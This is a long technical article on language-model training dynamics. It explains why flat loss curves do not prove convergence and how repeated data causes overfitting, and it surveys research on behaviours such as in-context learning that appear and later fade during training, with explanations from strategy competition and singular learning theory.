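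Outsiders cannot repeat these calculations for the leading closed models. In 2022, Hoffmann's team could list the size and token count of the largest language models of the day, including GPT-3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now generally publish neither number for their most capable models, so the public does not know where training stopped or how close to convergence it came.

### Why a flat loss curve proves little

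Learning-rate decay levels off the end of the loss curve whether or not the model has converged, so a flat curve is not enough to show convergence.

Chinchilla's learning rate followed a cosine curve from its peak down to a tenth of the peak. In such a run, the last fifth of the steps contributes less than 5% of the sum of the learning rates over all steps, or only 1.3% if the rate falls to zero instead. The weights barely move at the end of the run, so the loss is unlikely to change much.

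Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, built this effect into a formula for the whole loss curve:

L = L₀ + A · S₁^(−α) − C · S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far, a rough measure of how far the weights have moved. S₂ measures how much the learning rate has come down, which captures the extra drop in loss from decay. The constants L₀, A, C and α differ from those in the Chinchilla formula. The team fitted them to two runs of 20,000 steps with a model of about 600 million weights. The formula then predicted the loss curves of 60,000-step runs, using schedules that were not part of the fit, with an average error of about 0.2%.

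Late in a run whose learning rate decays, S₁ almost stops growing, so the progress that depends on it almost stops too, even if the loss is still far above L₀.

In a warmup-stable-decay schedule, the learning rate stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end, often over the last tenth. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the loss stays high and improves slowly during the constant phase, then drops sharply once the rate begins to fall. An engineer who looked at the slow phase might conclude that the model had nearly finished learning, just before its largest visible improvement in a long time. With a cosine schedule, improvement instead slows at the end, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026).

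Wen's team explain the difference by picturing a steep valley with a river running gently downhill through it, where height stands for loss. With a high learning rate, the model moves quickly downstream but bounces between the valley's sides, which keeps the loss high and hides the progress. When the learning rate falls, the model settles onto the river and the loss drops, but movement downstream becomes very slow. A flat loss curve at that stage means the bouncing has stopped, but the river may continue downhill for a long way.

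The picture is a conjecture about real language models, though it has some theoretical support. In *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) analyse a much simpler problem with a single minimum. They prove that simplified versions of language-model training methods hover above the minimum loss, at a distance that depends on the learning rate, and reach it only as the rate goes to zero. For ordinary gradient descent with certain kinds of noise, lowering the rate makes no difference.

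One way to test whether a flat loss curve means a model has converged is to raise the learning rate again and continue training. Wen's team did this with models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They lowered the rate to produce a finished model at 50 billion tokens, then raised it and went on to 100 billion and 200 billion, lowering it again each time. The resulting models were about as good as models from separate cosine runs tuned for each of those lengths, so the low learning rate at 50 billion tokens had only paused their improvement.

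### When longer training makes a model worse

The estimates so far assume an unlimited supply of fresh text. If a developer runs out and repeats text, the model can begin to learn peculiarities of that text that do not apply to other text. Its loss on the training text then keeps falling while its loss on held-out text, which it has never seen, starts to rise. Stopping training before that rise is the classic form of early stopping.

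Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, measured how many passes over the same text give the lowest held-out loss. In one experiment, they trained 18 models, with 11 million to 680 million weights, for 40 passes over the same 100 million tokens of web text. The best number of passes fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew. In another, they kept the model at 85 million weights and increased the text from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the best number fell from 14 to 9.

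Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models reduced and delayed the late rise in loss. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, so part of the rise must come from errors specific to each model. Four averaged models also performed better than a single model twice as wide that took as much compute to train as the four combined.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for large commercial runs. The models were small, each setting had only one run, and the team used a constant learning rate without weight decay, which usually limits this kind of overfitting. Their largest data set was about 55,000 times smaller than the one for the first stage of Olmo 3. Repeating data a few times seems to do little harm in more typical conditions. Schmidt and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to four passes raised the loss by only about 0.5%. Chinchilla's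 training made about 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia text, but about one or fewer over most of its other sources.

Repeating training data changes what convergence means. With unlimited fresh text, a converged model is the best that its size allows. With a small, repeated data set, the same training leads towards a model that fits its training data very well but predicts new text worse than it did earlier. Some of the model's skill on new text at its best checkpoint is therefore transient, because continuing the same training would destroy it, and developers use early stopping to preserve it.

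### What a loss gap leaves out

Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla gives some idea of how much a small difference in loss can matter. By the 2024 constants, Chinchilla's loss is only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's remaining distance from convergence is nearly three times that difference in loss. The original constants give larger numbers but almost the same ratio. Closing a gap of 4% could therefore substantially change what a model can do.

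The improvement was uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. Hoffmann and colleagues also had each model write 25,000 unprompted passages and scored them for toxic language with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference they considered negligible. The two models differ in size as well as in training, so these results can't predict what more training would do to either one. They do show that a fall in loss can come with a large change in one behaviour, almost none in another, and a decline in a third.

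Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, depended on its loss on the training distribution and not on how close it was to convergence. This is reassuring about average performance, but loss averaged over millions of tokens can stay the same while particular habits appear and disappear. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar point about their own smooth curves, comparing them to economic growth, which can be steady overall without revealing which technologies drive it.

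## Which learned behaviours have appeared and then faded with more training?

The best-documented case is in-context learning, the ability to solve a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Small networks trained on artificial tasks can learn to do this and then lose the ability while their training data stays the same. In real language models, researchers have recorded errors that appear and then disappear, a grammatical rule that small models lose and larger ones keep, and falling scores on some trick questions. Clear cases of a large model permanently losing a useful ability are hard to find.

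### From context to memory

A network can also store answers in its weights during training and ignore the examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-weights learning. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a task that either strategy could solve. The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from different alphabets, with 20 images of each. Each training sequence had eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. But each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could also memorise the labels of all 1,600 characters in the training set and answer without using the examples.

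Both strategies give the right answer during training, so training accuracy cannot reveal which one a network uses. The team wrote two tests that separate them:

- In the in-context test, the eight examples show two characters, four images of each, and the team labelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in every sequence. Memorised labels are useless here. A network that guesses between 0 and 1 scores 50%.
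- In the in-weights test, the labels are the ones from training, but none of the examples shows the same character as the ninth image. Only memory helps, and guessing scores 1 in 1,600.

The network was a 12-layer transformer, the design behind most language models. Stephanie Chan, one of the team, had earlier trained such networks with other colleagues for 500,000 steps and found that this kind of data strongly encouraged in-context learning. The new runs lasted up to 50 million steps. The in-context score peaked after the point where the earlier work had stopped, then faded away. Meanwhile the in-weights score slowly rose and the training loss kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have seen steady improvement.

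### What hastens or delays the loss

The team repeated the experiment with different data and networks:

| Change | Peak of in-context learning | Decline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| More images per character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
| More layers | No consistent effect | About the same |
| Wider layers | Higher | Slower |
| Moderately skewed data | Much later | Slower |
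| Extremely skewed data | Never appears | Not applicable |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | Still appears | None during the runs |

Adding characters probably helps in-context learning because the network then sees each one less often, which makes memorising harder. In a comparison of two data sets of 256,000 images each, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 characters (20 images each) than with 1,600 characters (160 images each).

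Skewed data has a few common characters and many rare ones, like the words in ordinary text. The team made each character's frequency proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its rank from most to least common. With 1,600 characters and α = 1, the most common character makes up about 13% of the data and most characters are rare. With α = 2, the ten most common make up about 94%, so a network that memorises those ten labels has almost solved the task and gains little from using the examples.

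L2 regularisation, a close relative of weight decay, adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. At moderate strengths, it kept in-context learning from declining for as long as the runs lasted, and in-weights learning (answering from memory) rose and then fell instead. When the penalty was too strong, in-context learning still faded, and the network did not develop in-weights learning either.

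In-context learning also faded when the team replaced the images with the numerical vectors that LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, uses to represent tokens. It faded every time it appeared, and sooner than with the images. These networks still only matched items to labels, so the result is only weak evidence about ordinary text. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) comes slightly closer to language by using three toy language tasks. In these tasks, a network's internal states are organised by meaning for a while and later only by the correct next word.

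### Why the variety of tasks matters

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, varied the number of distinct tasks in the training data. In one of their three settings, each task is an urn with a fixed mix of coloured balls. The network sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next. It can memorise the training urns and work out which one the balls come from, or it can estimate the mix from the balls it has seen, which also works for new urns.

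Suppose the training urns are 50% red and 10% red, and a new urn yields 30 red balls in the first 100. A network that has memorised the training urns matches the new urn to the 50% one and predicts a 50% chance that the next ball is red. A network that counts the balls drawn so far predicts about 30%. On the training urns, memorising predicts slightly better because it uses their exact mixes.

Networks trained on few tasks behaved as if they were memorising, and those trained on many behaved as if they were counting, which is the general strategy. Networks trained on an intermediate number started close to the general strategy and later switched to memorising. The same happened in the other two settings, where networks fitted straight-line relationships or classified items. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains this order by treating the early, general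 solution as an incomplete version of the memorising one.

The time before the switch grew faster than the number of tasks, so a network that still generalises at the end of its run may not have trained for long enough to switch. Nobody has shown that the same relationship holds for ordinary text, which contains an enormous variety of tasks, but if it did, the switch might require far more training than anyone could afford.

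### Experiments in which in-context learning lasted

A separate group, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), found in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* that in-context learning does not always fade. They trained small transformers for millions of steps on data where the context always included a relevant example and the model could also answer perfectly from memory. On Omniglot, in-context learning weakened after a few million steps but never completely disappeared. On a simpler artificial data set, it did not fade at all.

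Their explanation is that a network comes to use whichever strategy makes fewer errors on a given kind of input. In another Omniglot experiment, 20 common characters accounted for 90% of the questions and 1,603 rare ones for the rest. The network memorised the common characters almost at once, so it never used the examples for them. For the rare ones it used the examples at first and later switched to memory. A common character came up about 200 times in about 200 training steps, while a rare one took 100,000 steps to come up that often. When the team added enough random noise to the inputs in the artificial data set, memory never became reliable and in-context learning lasted.

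Ordinary text rewards both memory and in-context learning. At the start of a document, a model has no earlier text to use and must rely on what is stored in its weights. Further in, the earlier text often contains useful clues. Chan and colleagues still expect memory to replace in-context learning eventually wherever the model has seen enough examples, because memory works with or without helpful context. By the same reasoning, in-context learning should persist for rare material and for facts that appear only in the prompt.

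### Grokking, the reverse case

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. After much more training, it begins to get new ones right. The transient behaviour is the reliance on memorisation, which a general solution replaces. Singh and colleagues describe the loss of in-context learning as, in a sense, the opposite.

Grokking is sensitive to the details of training. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares two runs on three-digit addition that differed only in their random seed. In one, accuracy on new sums jumped after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens. In the other, the network never fully fitted even the training sums, and its accuracy on new ones remained no better than chance. The same study found that language models' internal representations of numbers improved smoothly from the start of pre-training. Its explanation is that pre-training keeps supplying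 varied text, whereas grokking starts with a fixed set of examples that a network can memorise.

### How BERT models handle unfamiliar words

*Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) reports a related loss in models trained on real text. It studied the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models trained on books and Wikipedia whose mid-run checkpoints are public. A person reading "the gluck is wug" can tell from its position that "gluck" is a noun. To test whether the models could do the same, the researchers replaced the noun and the adjective in simple sentences with random vectors. They then used a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a word's part of speech from the model's internal state. Averaged over three runs, the probe's accuracy rose sharply early in the models' training and fell to chance by the end. The paper calls the ability to identify a word's part of speech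 in this way *structural* in-context learning, because it depends only on the structure of the sentence.

With ordinary words, the models' use of context faded much more slowly. The team compared the probe's accuracy on the seventh layer, which can draw on the rest of the sentence, with its accuracy on the raw word vectors, which cannot. The seventh layer's advantage shrank to almost nothing, faster for common words than for rare ones. That advantage would also shrink if the word vectors simply improved, so scrambled sentences such as "The happy is dog" give stronger evidence that the models used context less. As training went on, the probe increasingly classified "happy" as an adjective even though it stood where a noun belongs.

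This slow change continued after step 20,000, although *Subspace Chronicles* found that the performance of BERT-type models on many tasks had stabilised by then. So a model's scores can settle while the way it reaches its answers is still changing. But a probe measures what a classifier can extract from a model's internal state, which may not be what the model uses to make predictions.

Anand and colleagues also saw structural in-context learning fade in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts text from left to right, as chatbots do. They connect this loss to the known tendency of otherwise capable models to respond bizarrely when asked to repeat a token that was very rare in training. In a small artificial version of the task, regularisation did not preserve the ability, but periodically resetting the word vectors during training did. Changing the training procedure can therefore make a transient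 behaviour last.

### From single words to longer sequences

The broadest evidence from real language models comes from *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025), which examined 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers and two other designs, and their training text came from two different collections.

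The team compared the models' predictions with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting word sequences in the training text. A 1-gram probability is how common a word is. A 2-gram probability also depends on the previous word, so "York" becomes likely after "New". A 5-gram probability uses the previous four words. At each checkpoint, the team measured how closely the model's probabilities for about 78,000 words in real sentences matched each kind of n-gram probability.

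The models' predictions first matched single-word frequencies most closely, then those of word pairs, and then those of longer sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones got worse. The order was the same across model designs, data sets and sizes, and runs with different random seeds were almost identical. Larger models' predictions moved further from the short-sequence frequencies. The early predictions were therefore a regular, temporary stage of training, though simple patterns did not disappear altogether. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity of meaning to the surrounding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities.

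An earlier experiment shows that a skill that fades during training may later return in a different form. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested Pythia models on artificial text generated from the frequencies of single words and word pairs. The models' loss on this text first fell, then rose as they relied less on such simple statistics. Later it fell below its earlier minimum, because the models had learned to infer the statistics from the text they were given.

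The same team found no such recovery in image classifiers. They edited pictures so that their colour distribution matched that of another class, for example by giving a dog the colours typical of goldfish pictures. Between roughly steps 16 and 4,096, the classifiers tended to assign these pictures to the class that matched their colours. This tendency disappeared with more training.

### A short-lived error and a lost rule

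Some behaviours that fade are mistakes. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) tested Pythia models on unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to supply that person's name. The right answer is "Mary", although the sentence mentions John twice and Mary once. At the start of training, the models chose between the two names at random. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the model with 160 million weights preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, though it later got nearly all of them right. Its loss on ordinary text did not reveal the problem, falling steadily from 3.73 to 2.68 between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

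Nine more runs of that model, with different random seeds, starting weights or data orders, all went through the same phase. So did models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. The preference for the wrong name was weak and ended within the first few per cent of training. The 160-million-weight model gave the repeated name an average probability of 2.4% and the correct one 1.2%.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) report a more worrying change, the loss of a correct rule. They trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested it on openings such as "Sue cried because", which should continue with "she". By step 925, the model chose "she" over "he" in 94% of the test items. By step 3,500, it almost always chose "he", although the training text still contained evidence for the rule. It continued to answer correctly for boys' names, so it could still complete such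 sentences with a pronoun. A general preference for "he", the more common pronoun, had overridden the rule.

The collapse began before the learning rate started to fall, so learning-rate decay did not cause it. The training text seems to have determined whether a model kept the rule. TinyStories is a collection of simple children's stories in which "she" often follows a girl's name. All nine models trained on it kept the rule, while none of the models trained on web text did. To test this, Li and Sreedhar changed "she" to "he" after girls' names in TinyStories. When they changed every instance, the rule disappeared in all three runs.

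Adding correct examples to the web text did not bring the rule back, even when those examples were three times as frequent as in TinyStories. In one run, the model followed the rule while the team was adding examples but lost it again after they stopped. The team's broader theory failed to predict how much evidence a model needs to keep a rule.

Whether models kept the rule also depended on their size. In public checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, the rule appeared early at every size. The smallest models then lost it, but those with 410 million weights or more did not. Most of today's language models are far larger, so this loss probably does not affect them.

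### Losses in larger models

Large models can also get worse at some tasks with more training. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) tested Pythia models at eight points between 4 billion and 300 billion training tokens. As training continued, the largest model, with 12 billion weights, got worse at as many as 8 of 12 tasks. The decline was clear on five tasks, and on those it was steeper in larger models. One of the five was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to true statements than to popular misconceptions. The researchers chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse, so the result doesn't show how common such declines are.

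A model's score can fall here without the model losing an ability. In one task, the model must give a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". A model that has not yet memorised the proverb is not strongly inclined to write "fonder", so its early success may come more from not knowing the proverb than from skill at following instructions. In that case, later training added a habit of completing the proverb, which interferes with the task.

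*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports similar tests on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. On many tasks, accuracy rose and then fell during training, especially in the larger models. In one task, models had to copy a sentence exactly, including its mistakes. The largest model's accuracy fell, rose sharply after about a billion tokens, and declined again towards the end of the run. This late decline matters more for released models than an error in the first few thousand steps, because it was still under way when training stopped.

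Evidence from a larger model suggests that in-context learning persists. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests five checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, an earlier Ai2 model, on finding the right label for an item among examples in the prompt. The model was 67% accurate by 630 billion tokens, and its preference for the right label was only slightly weaker at 3.9 trillion. Singh and colleagues had warned that overtrained small models might lose their in-context learning, but this model still had it at more than 500 tokens per weight. The test used only thirty prompts of each kind.

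Chan and colleagues weakened in-context learning in a commercial model, Google's 1.8-billion-weight Gemini Nano 1. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, such as "Where does Kaitlyn live?" (answer: "Kingston"). They then asked both the original and fine-tuned models the same questions after stating in the prompt that the person lived in Kjheergg, an invented city. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times, while the fine-tuned one did so four times and gave the memorised city twice. This shows that memorised facts can override the prompt, but the change came from new training data, so it is not a transient behaviour in the sense used here.

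Other changes in large models are reversible, so a behaviour that disappears at one checkpoint may return at a later one. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports mode-hopping, in which models with up to 70 billion weights switch suddenly between memorised patterns and in-context learning at neighbouring checkpoints.

Missing checkpoints may also hide some behaviours that appeared and then faded. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tracks features, which are patterns in the weights that turn a model's internal state into a prediction. In Pythia-1B, 24% of these features peaked early and then decayed. Few did so in OLMo 2 7B, which lacks checkpoints from before step 150. Repeating the Pythia analysis without the checkpoints before step 256 reduced the share to 0.02%, so OLMo 2 7B may have had similar features that the analysis missed. But the early features in Pythia decayed mostly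 between steps 512 and 1,600, in about the first 1% of the run, long before the finished model was ready for release.

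## Why would training build a behaviour and later replace it?

Training lowers the loss, so we would expect a strategy with a lower loss to eventually replace one with a higher loss. It is less clear why the worse strategy appears at all. A network that ends up relying on memory could have done so from the start, without first learning to use the examples in the prompt. One explanation is that the temporary strategy is quicker to learn and shares parts with its replacement. Another is that it is simpler, and that simplicity matters most when a network has seen little data.

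### Two strategies that share a layer

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a network small enough to analyse piece by piece. Most of the team had worked on the 2023 experiments in which in-context learning faded. The new network was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and none of the other processing layers that transformers usually have. At each position in a sequence, an attention head picks out positions up to that point and copies information from them.

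The task was the same as in 2023, but with shorter prompts. Each prompt showed two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a query image for the network to label. One of the labelled images always showed the same character as the query, usually in a different drawing. The 12,800 characters included rotated and mirrored copies, and their labels were again fixed.

To find out which strategy the network used, the team swapped the two labels in the prompt. Suppose two characters were labelled 24 and 25 in training, and the prompt reverses them. When asked about the character that used to be 24, a network that learns from the prompt answers 25, and one that relies on training answers 24. In-context learning dominated at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then the network switched to the associations from training.

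The network's final strategy was to use its memory of which label belonged with the query to choose among the labels in the prompt. When the right label appeared in the prompt next to the wrong image, the network still chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When the right label was missing from the prompt, the network produced it only 0.08% of the time. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

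Both strategies need the two layers to work together:

- For in-context learning, the first-layer heads copy information from each image to the label that follows it. The second-layer heads then find the label whose image resembles the query and copy that label to the output.
- For the hybrid strategy, the first-layer heads draw on the label itself and ignore the image before it. The team believes they turn each label into something like a typical picture of its character. The second-layer heads again find the label that matches the query and copy it.

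The second layer does the same job in both cases. Only the first layer has to change.

### Swapping layers between checkpoints

The team tested this by combining layers from different checkpoints of one run. They replaced the second layer of every checkpoint with the one from the end of training. Except early in the run, when the network had learned little, these combined networks behaved almost exactly like the originals, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. When the team instead kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second layer from later ones, the behaviour stopped changing. So the change of strategy happened in the first layer.

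Sharing a layer also helps explain why in-context learning appeared. The team shuffled the labels in every sequence so that only in-context learning could solve the task, then trained a new network on this data. Progress stalled for a long time, but when they gave the network a finished second layer from the original run, it learned quickly. Networks therefore acquired in-context learning more easily when the data also allowed the strategy that would later replace it.

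That finished second layer might have carried traces of earlier in-context learning, so the team repeated the test with a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid strategy. Its second layer also enabled in-context learning, but only when taken from a checkpoint between roughly 10 million and 32 million sequences. The layer had not learned enough to help before that point, and had probably become too specialised afterwards.

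### Three conditions for a temporary strategy

Singh and colleagues conclude that in-context learning appeared temporarily because it met three conditions:

- It was useful, since it lowered the loss on the training data.
- It was on the way, since a network learning the hybrid strategy built most of what in-context learning needed.
- It was fast, since it formed before the hybrid strategy was complete.

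To test whether speed mattered, the team took networks that had already begun to learn the hybrid strategy and moved them to the ordinary training data. Networks from early checkpoints still went through a phase of in-context learning, but those from late checkpoints never did, because the hybrid strategy was already in place.

The network can develop the hybrid strategy without first developing in-context learning. When the team prevented the first-layer heads from drawing on the preceding image, in-context learning never appeared, and the hybrid strategy developed almost as usual. The random starting weights also did not contain a nearly finished version of in-context learning. When the team disabled the three first-layer heads that had supported it and retrained from the same start, other heads took over after a slight delay.

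### A toy version of the race

The team condensed this explanation into a small mathematical model. It has four lists of numbers, or vectors, called a, b, c and d, and gradient descent adjusts them to lower this loss:

L = (E₁ + μ₁) × E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

E₁ = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E₂ = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

A star marks a vector's target value. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the result. E₁ is the error of in-context learning and E₂ that of the hybrid strategy. Both errors depend on b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The vectors a and d represent the two roles of the first layer.

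The offset μ₁ puts in-context learning at a disadvantage. The first part of the loss is a product, so a perfect hybrid strategy reduces it to zero, but perfect in-context learning still leaves μ₁ × E₂. The term with α represents competition for the first layer, and it increases the loss unless a or d is zero.

A simplified case shows how this produces a temporary strategy. Suppose b and c are already correct, each error falls from 1 to 0 as the model learns the corresponding strategy, α is 0.1, and the full competition penalty is 0.1.

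| What the network has learned | Loss with μ₁ = 0.1 | Loss with μ₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 | 1 |
| In-context learning only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both strategies | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid strategy only | 0 | 0 |

In the team's simulation, a had 20 entries and d had 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so in-context learning came first and removed most of the loss. After that, μ₁ was the only remaining reason to learn the hybrid strategy. In the simplified case, this reduces the pressure to learn it by a factor of eleven, because E₂ is now multiplied by 0.1 instead of 1.1. The hybrid strategy still forms, but slowly. As it does, in-context learning lowers the loss less and the competition penalty for keeping it rises, so it disappears.

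This replacement happens only if both μ₁ and α are nonzero. If μ₁ is 0, in-context learning alone brings the loss to zero, so nothing pushes the network to develop the hybrid strategy. If α is 0, the hybrid strategy still develops, but nothing removes in-context learning.

In the simulation, the hybrid strategy's error also got slightly worse for a short time, just as in-context learning was nearly complete. The team had not designed this effect into the simulation, and when they went back to the real network's loss curves, they found a similar temporary worsening.

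### How to make in-context learning last

The toy model predicts that the faster strategy will persist if it is as good as its rival in the long run. In-context learning had a disadvantage in the original data because it compared the query with a different drawing of the same character, whereas the hybrid strategy compared the query with a label, which was always the same. The team removed this disadvantage by making the matching image in the prompt identical to the query.

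In-context learning then appeared and stayed. The same happened in a 12-layer transformer like the one from 2023. In-context learning declined in this larger network's ordinary run, though it had not completely gone by the end, but it showed no sign of declining when the images were identical.

This is good evidence for the race, because the team used the explanation to choose a change, and the change had the predicted effect. It also shows that the same ability can be transient on one data set and apparently an equilibrium behaviour on another. Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases exactly, so it may favour in-context learning more than varied drawings do, but these experiments do not test that.

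"Apparently" is needed because a training run of any length can end too soon. When the team added the usual extra processing layers to the small network and used only five drawings per character, in-context learning disappeared and later came back. The team restricted its main analysis to the simpler network partly because such reversals made it hard to tell which strategy was final.

### Ridge regression against memorised tasks

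The race explains one change of strategy in terms of the parts of one network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general explanation that does not depend on how a network implements each strategy.

The experiments used linear regression. Each prompt has up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight input numbers and an output, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus random noise. A "task" is one set of eight weights. All the examples in a prompt come from the same task, and the network has to predict the output for new inputs without being told the weights.

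The network can do this well in two ways. It can use ridge regression, which estimates the weights from the examples in the prompt and shrinks them slightly towards zero to limit the effect of noise. This works for any task drawn from the same distribution. It can also memorise the training tasks and average them, giving more influence to those that fit the examples. As with the urns of coloured balls, memorising works slightly better on the training tasks and worse on new ones. The difference shrinks as the number of training tasks grows, because some memorised task is likely to be close to any new one.

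The team trained transformers with 2.65 million weights for 150,000 steps and varied the number of training tasks:

| Training tasks | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 | Directly, or almost directly, to memorised tasks |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression first, then to memorised tasks |
| 182 and 256 | Ended between the two |
| 362 or more | To ridge regression, with no later switch |

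In the runs with 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell and then rose again. With 16 tasks it was lowest after about 2,600 steps, and with 128 tasks after about 14,700. More variety in the data delayed the switch and, beyond a certain point, seemed to prevent it.

### What counts as a simple solution

Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They take their measure of complexity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

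Each solution has a region of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the *local learning coefficient*. A low λ means that many small changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged, so the weights don't need to be set very precisely.

In the toy model with two thermometers, for example, any two weights that add up to 1 are perfect when the thermometers always agree. The nearly perfect settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the readings were unrelated, only one pair of weights would be perfect, the nearly perfect settings would form a small ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, gives the general rule that λ is half the number of weights if the best setting is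 unique and the loss rises in every direction around it, and less if a whole line or surface of settings is equally good.

### The free-energy formula

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every possible setting of the weights and moves probability towards the settings that fit the data. The total probability near a solution depends on how well the solution fits and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well. Sumio Watanabe's formula combines the two in a quantity called the free energy:

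F = n·ℓ + λ·ln n + smaller terms

Here n is the number of samples, ℓ is the average loss of the solution, and ln is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

The second term reflects how the region of good fit around the solution shrinks as the number of samples, n, grows. A Bayesian learner can detect differences in average loss of about 1/n, so the region's volume is proportional to n^(−λ). Free energy is a negative logarithm, so this volume contributes λ·ln n.

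The loss term grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with its logarithm. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore win at first, but a complex one with a lower loss wins eventually. If Δℓ is the loss that the complex solution saves per sample and Δλ is its extra complexity, the switch comes when

n·Δℓ = Δλ·ln n

For example, let Δλ be 50. The table compares the penalty for that extra complexity with the total reduction in loss, for two values of Δℓ.

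| Samples | Complexity cost | Loss saved if Δℓ = 0.01 | Loss saved if Δℓ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 461 | 100 | 10 |
| 54,500 | 545 | 545 | 55 |
| 670,000 | 671 | 6,700 | 670 |
| 2,000,000 | 725 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

When the complex solution saves 0.01 per sample, it takes over at about 54,500 samples. When it saves only 0.001, it takes over at about 670,000, roughly twelve times as many.

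This fits the results for linear regression. With few tasks, memorising them is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so the network never needs ridge regression. With more tasks, memorising becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks, so the network uses ridge regression for a while, and for longer as the number of tasks grows.

If a replacement lowers the loss only slightly, the switch might not come until after any real run has ended. Under the formula, though, the reduction would have to be tiny. Suppose a run lasts for 15 trillion tokens and each token counts as one independent sample. With a complexity gap of 50, the switch would come after the end only if the replacement lowered the loss by less than about one ten-billionth per token. With a gap of a million, the threshold would be about two millionths, which is the average increase from a habit that adds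 one unit of loss on one token in 500,000. But a gap of a million corresponds to two million extra weights that each need a precise value, which is a lot for one rare habit. If large models followed the formula exactly, they would therefore have time to replace most habits that raise the loss.

### Does real training follow the formula?

Carroll and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring loss and complexity. To estimate a trained network's complexity, λ, they repeatedly made small random changes to its weights and recorded how much the loss rose on average. As expected, memorising reduced loss by less as the number of tasks increased. The networks that memorised also became more complex, and their complexity passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where temporary ridge regression began to appear.

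Above 32 tasks, though, the measured complexity of memorising stopped rising, which the explanation does not predict. The team suggests that these networks may have memorised the tasks incompletely. They also could not measure the complexity of memorising hundreds of tasks, because no network trained on that many ended up memorising them.

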